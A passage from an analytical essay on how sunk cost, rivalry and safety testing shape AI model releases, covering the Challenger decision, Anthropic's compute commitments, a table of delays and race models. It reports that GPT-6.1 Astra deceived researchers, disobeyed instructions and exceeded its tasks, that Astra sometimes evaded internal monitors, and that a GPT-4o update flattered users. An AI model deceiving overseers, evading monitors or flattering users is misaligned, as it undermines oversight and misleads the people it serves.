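However, momentum could also be stronger when there is no commercial reason to stop. A manager at Sony Ericsson who wanted to cancel a phone could argue that it would lose money, but a safety team has to argue against a product that everyone else in the company has good reason to want. The team's colleagues have probably also used the model for weeks and found it helpful.

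A reviewer's good opinion of a model could affect how they read a safety test. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, and will approve it only if the chance is at least 80%. A test then gives a result that is four times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. The reviewer should lower their estimate to 69% and withhold approval. But if they like the model and treat the result as only one and a half times as likely from an unsafe model, their estimate falls to 86% and they approve it. They have still considered the test and applied the same threshold, and may sincerely believe that the evidence was weak.

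Participants in the valve experiment also had fewer options than an AI company has. They could only continue or withdraw the product, whereas a company can delay a model, add safeguards or offer it to a few customers. A delay does not write off the money spent on training, because the company still has the model afterwards. Sunk cost should therefore make a company reluctant to cancel a model but fairly willing to spend more on making it safe. The holds OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 fit this pattern, since they were mostly delays and restrictions. They are therefore weak evidence that either company would abandon an expensive model if no safeguard worked.

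Attention seemed to protect weak projects at Sony Ericsson, but attention to a safety problem may make a project easier to stop. When OpenAI announced its finding about Astra's hacking abilities, it publicly committed itself to doing something about them, and a quiet release would have been embarrassing. An internal report seen only by people who want to rescue the launch would not create the same pressure.

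### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger is a better comparison, because its reviewers were judging safety and the shuttle had flown successfully many times. On 28 January 1986 it broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, published its findings that June.

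The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature on the coldest previous launch, after which they had found that hot gas had leaked past a seal. The forecast for the next morning was far colder. NASA officials at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who managed the boosters, objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. In it, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching.

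Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. The engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe, and their data were not good enough. They had looked mainly at flights with damaged seals, which had launched on both warm and cold days. The commission looked at all the flights and found a clearer pattern. Heat had damaged seals on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, but on every launch below that temperature.

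NASA also had a formal rule that could have stopped the flight. In 1985, after a seal had burned through, Marshall placed a constraint on further launches until someone resolved the problem. The manager responsible then overrode the constraint by issuing waivers for six flights in a row before Challenger. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

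In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to the second shuttle flight in 1981, when engineers first found that hot gas had eroded a seal. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the engineers analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a safety margin and accepted the damage. This gave them a precedent for accepting similar damage on later flights. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and she rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Normalisation of deviance resembles absorption, except that nobody set out to loosen the criterion and the people involved believed they were following the rules.

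Vaughan's account fits the experiments on optimism well, but it fits sunk cost less well. Every successful flight strengthened the belief that the joint was safe, and the engineers had a single evening to overcome that belief. But NASA would still have had the shuttle and its cargo if it had waited for a warmer day. It had already postponed this launch several times for other reasons, which shows it was willing to delay when it recognised a problem as a reason to do so.

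There was also outside pressure. NASA had promised a rapidly rising number of flights, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to satisfy a major customer. But unlike Boeing with the 737 MAX, NASA was not rushing to match a rival's new product, and no competitor would have gained much if Challenger had flown a few days later. The launch is therefore good evidence that an organisation can override a safety warning when it is not in a close race, though, like the Boeing crashes, it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

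An AI company could normalise a safety problem in the same way. Each release that does not lead to a disaster makes the next one look safer, even if nobody has tried very hard to misuse the models. Astra's occasional ability to evade OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tests, for example, could begin as an alarming result and become a routine line in the system card. Researchers could detect this by comparing how a company responds each time the same problem occurs. In 2026, OpenAI's response did not weaken, since it paused training after the security failures of both July and September.

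### Money spent and money owed

AI companies also have to pay for computing they have not used yet. Anthropic's share prospectus, as updated on 2 November 2026, listed about $895.4 billion of committed future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Another update eight days later raised the figure to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

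Anthropic has not yet paid these commitments, so they are not sunk costs. It has spent far less so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculated that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. Anthropic has also spent revenue, which covered much of the $9.7 billion cost of computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The breakdown of what it owes comes from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

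| Anthropic's finances | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure for research, January to June 2026 | $9.7 billion | Kahn |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, 30 September 2026 | $146.6 billion | Nolan |
| Commitments due within 12 months of that date | $69.8 billion | Radar Digital |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030, including those above | $447.5 billion | Radar Digital |
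| All commitments, some running to 2045 | $895.4 billion | Nolan |
| Part of the total that depends on conditions or that a party may be able to end | $213.8 billion | Radar Digital |

Anthropic would still owe many of these payments if it used less computing. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of the $518 billion of planned spending in an earlier draft of the prospectus was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. For example, if Anthropic buys less from Google than it promised, it must pay the difference.

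A bill that a company must pay whether or not it releases a model is not a reason to release it, just as money already spent is not. Suppose Larkfield owes $50 million a month for computers. Its existing products bring in $30 million a month, and a new model would bring in another $30 million. Delaying the model by a month would lose Larkfield $30 million of revenue but wouldn't change the $50 million it owes. The bill matters only if Larkfield might be unable to pay it. Without the new model, Larkfield is short $20 million a month, which it could cover for about four years if it had $1 billion in the bank. If it had only $10 million, it would run out of money in the first month, and its managers would have a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

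Anthropic is much closer to the first situation. It earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If holding a new model for six weeks cut its revenue by a tenth during that time, it would lose roughly $800 million, which it could easily afford because that is about half of one per cent of the money it had available.

A long hold would be harder. The commitments due in the first 12 months average about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. After those 12 months, they average about $29 billion a quarter through the end of 2030. Kahn reported that Anthropic told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If it withheld its best models for a year or two, it might have to raise much more money or renegotiate its contracts. Managers who foresee this could become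 less willing to adopt a safety criterion that might require such a hold.

Kahn also pointed out that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has to keep paying for computing even if those customers switch to a rival's better model, so its commitments make competition more dangerous. In this respect, the commitments are better evidence that rivals drive release decisions than that projects have their own momentum.

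*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the same filing that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Meeting that definition is one of the conditions for Anthropic's promises to delay to take effect. The largest payments under its commitments are therefore likely to fall due in the same years that it may have to decide whether those promises require it to wait.

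Anthropic's directors would be legally free to delay a release. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty protects a decision to hold back a model, but it doesn't specify how to strike the balance. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it may be a poor guide to what the company would do.

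There is no direct evidence that sunk cost led any AI company to release a model. Anthropic's filing links its commitments to a need for revenue, not to a particular release. The former employees Leike, Robinson and Coxon complained about products, haste and rivalry, not about money already spent. The case for sunk cost rests on research into other products, and even there the evidence is stronger for optimism and the wish to finish than for sunk cost.

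AI companies could test their own reviewers for this effect with an experiment like Schmidt's. They could give all the reviewers the same safety results, description of abilities and expected revenue for an imaginary model, but tell half that training had cost $50 million and the other half that it had cost $5 billion. If the second group approved the release more often, the companies would know that the training cost was affecting their reviewers' decisions when it should not.

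## Do releases stop for safety or for poor performance?

All four views make predictions about the models that companies delay or never release. It would support the companies' account if they regularly held back finished models because of safety tests, and the critics' account if they held back only models that can't match competitors' models. Every weak model that a company cancels is also evidence against the idea that a nearly finished project is almost impossible to stop.

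### Models that were not good enough

In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the company's developer conference that its next major model would arrive in June. The model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed that date. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, that Google was still trying to improve the model's abilities, particularly in coding. Google had updated the training data in late June, but the results fell short of expectations. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 3% after the report.

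A DeepMind employee told Axios that the problem began earlier, when Google was defending its search business against ChatGPT and did not prioritize agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026), a Chinese account of the Axios report, adds that six current and former employees named low morale as one cause of the delay. Google denied that morale was holding its models back.

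Google eventually abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro and, on 30 September, announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Selected cybersecurity partners got it first. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general access on 13 October, about 15 weeks after the end of June. Argon still trailed rival models on two of the four coding benchmarks in Google's own announcement. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, relays Bloomberg's report that some employees had found it lacking in internal tests, which Google told Bloomberg was inaccurate.

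In this case, competition delayed a release. Google kept launching its smaller, cheaper Flash models, but a flagship visibly worse than rival models could have damaged the company's reputation more than having no new flagship. Google also gave up a model its chief executive had publicly promised, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the momentum view.

Meta had a similar problem a year earlier. In April 2025, it previewed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had moved the launch from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Some staff doubted that the model was enough of an advance to justify a release. Pastor's *New Large Generative AI Models Face Continuous Delays* describes the same difficulty at OpenAI and Anthropic,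 where making models larger no longer brought large improvements. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 but never released it. Bloomberg reported that the model was better than its predecessor, but not by enough to justify its size and cost.

In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed another model, code-named Avocado, because it trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Meta released it in April as Muse Spark. Avocado was already better than Meta's previous models, so Meta delayed it almost entirely because of how it compared with rivals.

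Elon Musk promised that xAI would give paying users an early version of Grok 3.5 in the first full week of May 2025. In late June, he wrote that the model would be called Grok 4 and needed "one more big run" of training for coding. xAI launched it on 9 July. Musk later postponed Grok 5 from the end of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and in January xAI said it was still training the model.

A shortage of computing power can also delay a good model. In April 2025, Altman postponed GPT-5 by a few months, partly because combining its features was harder than expected and partly because OpenAI wanted enough capacity to meet demand. OpenAI released the model in August.

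### Delays counted by reason

OpenAI first held back a language model over safety in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

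The next clear safety delay among well-known language models came in July 2025, when Altman postponed an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to run more safety tests. He had already postponed it in June to improve its performance, because his researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that was worth adding.

Companies held back releases for safety much more often in 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, dates the change to Anthropic's Mythos models and their hacking abilities. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) covers the August slowdown that affected Astra, and Amodei's November essay covers the pause in Anthropic's general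 releases.

OpenAI went furthest, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 when it had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up a model customers would have wanted. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, which made the cancellation easier.

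The table lists 18 prominent delays, restrictions and cancellations of language models. It leaves out pauses in training, which the public can't match to a particular launch. A dash means no length is given.

| Model and date | Company | Stated or reported reason | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI | Safety: fake news, spam, impersonation | Nearly 9 months | OpenAI |
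| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Google | Mixed: safety checks and further refinement | 9 weeks | Google |
| Claude 3.5 Opus, 2024 | Anthropic | Performance: too small an improvement | Never released | Bloomberg |
| GPT-5, April 2025 | OpenAI | Performance: integration and computing capacity | A few months | Altman |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, May 2025 | Meta | Performance: too small an improvement | From April to autumn or later | Wall Street Journal |
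| Grok 3.5, May 2025 | xAI | Performance: more training needed | 9 weeks, then launched as Grok 4 | Musk |
| Open-weight model, June 2025 | OpenAI | Performance: adding a research advance | Several weeks | Altman |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI | Safety: more tests | About 3 weeks | Altman |
| Grok 5, late 2025 | xAI | Performance: training unfinished | Into 2026 | Musk |
| Avocado, March 2026 | Meta | Performance: behind rivals | A few weeks | New York Times |
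| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic | Safety: hacking ability | Selected customers only | Siegler |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Government order | Less than 3 weeks | Reuters |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | OpenAI | Government request | – | Reuters |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro, June 2026 | Google | Performance: weak coding | Never released | Reuters |
| GLM-5.3 weights, 2026 | Z.ai | Safety: hacking ability | – | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
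| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | Safety: hacking ability | Several weeks | PYMNTS |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Safety: deception, unauthorised actions | Cancelled | Ray |
| New frontier models, November 2026 | Anthropic | Safety: weak misuse filters | Open-ended | Amodei |

Performance or technical trouble explains eight of the cases, safety explains seven, and government intervention explains two. Gemini Ultra is a mixed case, because Google gave both safety and performance reasons when it announced the model in December 2023 and made customers wait until February.

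In 2024 and 2025, six of the seven delays were for performance. In 2026, five were for safety and two for performance, so the critics' view describes the earlier years better. Companies in the table abandoned two models for performance (Claude 3.5 Opus and Gemini 3.5 Pro) and one for safety (GPT-6.1 Astra).

### Delays that companies announce and delays they hide

These totals depend on what became public. Companies themselves gave or confirmed almost all the safety reasons, but outsiders know why Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth, Avocado and Gemini 3.5 Pro were late mainly because employees talked to reporters. Companies have more reason to publicize safety concerns, which let them present themselves as responsible, than poor performance, which hurts their standing with customers and investors. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

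Uneven reporting could easily hide the real ratio of safety delays to performance delays. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, but if outsiders learned of 90% of safety delays and only 30% of performance delays, the seven known safety cases would represent about eight real ones, and the eight known performance cases about 27. Performance delays would then be more than three times as common.

Companies could also describe a stop for poor performance as a stop for safety, or the reverse. Siegler reports that cynics offered other explanations for the safety pauses of August 2026: the companies might have wanted to shut out competitors, wanted to cut spending before selling shares, or run out of computing power. A real safety problem could exist alongside any of these, and a company with several reasons to wait will naturally mention the most flattering one.

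Google could have presented its delay as a safety measure. Asked about Gemini 3.5 Pro, its spokesperson said that Google was testing several models with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". A reader who hadn't heard about the weak coding results could take this to mean a security review. Mills observed that, given the debate about AI safety, people might judge Google's extra time less harshly. Investors may encourage companies to attribute delays to safety. Alphabet's shares fell after the report of weak results, whereas Anthropic's rose after it announced its safety delay, though other news could have affected either price.

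A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model may also disguise the problem as a technical one by saying that the model "needs more work", especially if a full explanation would invite regulators to investigate. Outsiders might tell the difference by comparing the model's test results from before and after the delay. If its coding scores rise while its refusal rate stays the same, the company probably spent the time on performance. But companies seldom publish results from the earlier version.

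GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* avoids some of these problems by counting more systematically where models launch. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, measuring delays against the US launch date. It found 68 cases in which a company released a model late in the EU or UK, or not at all. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law, and nine to other causes such as limited computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

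This method works without leaks about planned dates, because a model launched in America must already have been ready for at least some customers. It can't count models that failed a safety or performance test and were never released anywhere. The GovAI figures are therefore useful mainly as a warning against attributing every late release to one of those two tests.

### Launch dates and leaderboards

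A rival's launch can lead a company to speed up a release as well as delay one. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to strong reviews, and on 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. The Verge reported that the company had also brought forward the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, which had been planned for later in December.

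OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the company had worked on the model for months and did not launch it that week because of the code red. OpenAI could have spent months on the model and still launched it two weeks early in response to the code red. Those two weeks could have gone to more testing or further improvements. S&P Global (2026), a financial research company, noted that GPT-5.2 led on several demanding reasoning benchmarks but scored lower on some others, so OpenAI had not waited until the model led on every benchmark.

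Launches also cluster. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models or updates in the same week of early September 2026. If each company made major launches at random times, averaging one every six weeks, all four would launch in the same week about once in 1,300 weeks. The companies may be reacting to each other, or to the same conference season or new chips.

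Leaderboards influence which version of a model a company releases. Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, ranks models by having users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick in second place. Meta got that score with an "experimental chat version" that it had tuned for conversation and did not offer for download. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the Arena later tested it.

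*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before the release of Llama 4. The study found that a few companies could test variants privately and publish only their best score, which made the rankings misleading.

Choosing the best of many scores raises a ranking even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional company, submits 27 equally good variants, and that random variation in the votes typically moves each rating by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 ratings will then be about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead suggests that a model would win about 53% of its contests against an opponent that is actually equally good. That small advantage can decide which of several closely matched models comes first.

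Companies with access to data from the Arena can also train their models on the kinds of questions its users ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that this produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made from such questions. A gain of that size would raise a 20% win rate to about 42%. The paper warned that these gains reflected adaptation to the Arena more than general quality. A model that has learned to please voters can therefore meet a company's performance standard for release without being more useful, and pleasing people can itself become a safety problem.

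### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Within days of updating GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, OpenAI learned that the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company approved the update, which it soon regretted.

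The problem began in training, when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guide reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then put the updated model through its usual checks. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

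Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some worried about the change in its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly identified sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

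The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model might help a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It measured hallucination (making up facts) and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold a model update with good scores because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The test could hardly have corrected the mistake, because it measured approval, which training had rewarded too heavily. A model would score well by flattering users, which is the behaviour that the testers should have caught.

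OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

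OpenAI had no sycophancy criterion for the update to fail, so releasing it was not strictly an override. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival or a deadline. Still, the company acted on a measured sign of the update's popularity despite a conflicting worry that it had not measured. A competitive company will probably make this mistake often if it judges performance with numbers and safety partly by impressions.

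Afterwards, OpenAI made hallucination, deception, reliability and personality formal grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. These changes tightened the criteria, which is the opposite of absorption. Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it deceived the company's researchers. The new rule may have contributed to that decision, but so may the fact that a deceptive model could by then do far more damage.

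### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it on 23 October 2026. Removing cyberattack material from the model's training lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot made the change as fears grew that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

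Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without Moonshot's filters or account monitoring, so Moonshot had a particular reason to change the model itself. A lack of hacking knowledge is harder to get around than a filter, though a skilled attacker could train the model on hacking material again.

The reduction lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of test problems it failed. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot kept more than four fifths of the improvement, and an attacker would still get a much better tool than Moonshot had offered before. By accepting a lower score, Moonshot showed that it was willing to give up some performance, but that doesn't establish that a model scoring 81% is safe.

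Moonshot probably lost few customers by doing this. On the Kimi website, it advertised a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most buyers care more about coding than hacking, so the model could still perform well enough to release with a deliberately lower hacking score. The choice would have been harder if removing the material had lowered the model's coding score by ten points.

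Kimi K3.1 Pro is not in the table of delays because Moonshot changed the model and still launched it. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit certain functions and train their models to refuse some requests, usually without announcing a later release date. A list of delayed releases therefore misses much of the influence of safety testing. It misses even more of the influence of performance testing, since Meta dropped most of its 27 private variants and nobody called them cancelled models.

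## Does it pay to release early when rivals do?

A company that cuts its safety tests short because a rival is about to launch may have weighed the gains and losses correctly, or it may have misjudged them. Better advice could help if it misjudged them, but otherwise it will keep rushing until its incentives change.

### A worked example with two companies

Larkfield and Norwick, the fictional rivals, have built similar models, and each must choose between short and long testing without knowing the other's choice. If one tests for less time, it launches first. Launching first is worth $100 million, launching together is worth $50 million each, and launching second is worth $20 million.

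Each release could also cause an accident that does 4,000 of harm. The chance is 5% after short testing and 1% after long testing. The company bears 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people bear the rest. Its expected cost is therefore 5% × 4,000 × 10% = 20 after short testing and 4 after long testing. The table shows the results after subtracting these costs, with Larkfield's first.

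| | Norwick tests long | Norwick tests short |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield tests long | 46, 46 | 16, 80 |
| Larkfield tests short | 80, 16 | 30, 30 |

If Norwick tests long, Larkfield earns 80 by rushing and 46 by testing long. If Norwick rushes, Larkfield earns 30 by rushing and 16 by testing long. Rushing earns more in both cases, and Norwick faces the same choice. So both rush and earn 30 each, although they would each have earned 46 if both had tested long. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else loses far more than the companies do, because the expected harm to other people rises from 72 to 360.

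The result changes if the companies bear more of the harm. Short testing adds 160 to the expected harm of a release, and it gains a company 50 if its rival tests long and 30 if its rival also tests short. If a company bears more than about 31% of the added harm, its share exceeds 50, so long testing is its best choice whatever its rival does. Between about 19% and 31%, its share is between 30 and 50, so each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival.

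A smaller prize for launching first has a similar effect. If first place were worth 60 and second place 40, a company would gain only 10 by rushing, less than the 16 that rushing adds to its expected costs. Both companies would therefore test long, even though they bear only 10% of the harm.

### Telling rivalry from sunk cost

Suppose each company has also spent 500 on training. Subtracting 500 from every cell turns Larkfield's 80 into −420 and its 46 into −454, so rushing still beats long testing by 34 when Norwick tests long, and by 14 when Norwick rushes. Every outcome is now a loss, but Larkfield's best choice is the same.

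If reviewers approve a hypothetical model more readily only because it cost more to train, rivalry can't explain the difference, and escalation of commitment probably does. Real releases are harder to compare because expensive models are often better and earn more.

A rival's delay provides the opposite test. If Norwick postpones its launch by three months, Larkfield can restore its long tests without losing first place. It should do so if it was rushing because of Norwick, but it would probably keep its launch date if it was rushing for internal reasons. Google's failure to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 gave its competitors a similar chance to test for longer, and their internal testing schedules from that summer could show whether they took it.

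### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

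A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The race settles where the gain equals the cost:

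*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

In the model, *μ* is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, and *e* is the enmity between teams. When *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams both choose complete safety, but with five teams the safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. More enmity also reduces safety, while a larger *μ* increases it because skill then matters more than taking risks.

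Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same parameter values, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that discovers it is weak compensates by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's margin over the second team limits how safe it can be and still win.

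*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) models competing states and finds that ignorance about capabilities is always safest in the model. Public information is usually safer than private information, for example when enmity is low and capability matters little. It is more dangerous only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Leading AI companies can see from benchmarks that they are close, so how much a small lead is worth matters a great deal to them.

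### Rivals who meet again

In both the worked example and the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors choose their level of safety once. Real companies launch several models a year and can respond to each other. Suppose Larkfield and Norwick both test long until one of them rushes, and then both rush every later launch. The first to rush earns 80 on that launch and 30 on each later one, instead of 46 on every launch. Larkfield does better by testing long if it values each future launch more than 68% as much as the one before it. A company that expects the next few models to decide the race has less reason to keep testing long for the sake of later launches.

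This arrangement works only if each company can see that the other has cut its tests. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a similar problem with two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other back. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, so the firms' expectations of each other matter.

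If the risk is constant, their condition for when both firms would gain by slowing down together is simple. Suppose that racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research advances at half the racing speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research then lowers each firm's profit growth by about five percentage points a year, which is worthwhile only if racing carries a disaster risk above roughly 5% a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they would accept a risk that most other people would find alarming.

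Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its capabilities until it deploys them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* found that information is dangerous, but its teams can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. A firm in the newer model can also use it to detect and respond to a breach of restraint.

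People's behaviour in such races is less calculated than either model assumes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a participant forward one and a half steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if the participant won or tied. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

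The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, and participants who were behind tended to take more risks.

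Copying a rival's unsafe choice can be a sensible way to punish the rival in a repeated game. Ignoring the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk is harder to defend, particularly since the participants bore that risk themselves. The experiment suggests that some people rush because they are afraid of falling behind, even when the odds don't justify it. The participants weren't executives, though, and a company has more time and advice than they did.

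### Minimum standards and waiting periods

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, modelled the choice of launch date. Two companies develop models that get better and less harmful with time, though the improvement slows. A company that releases its model at time *t* earns

profit = *e*^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × market share

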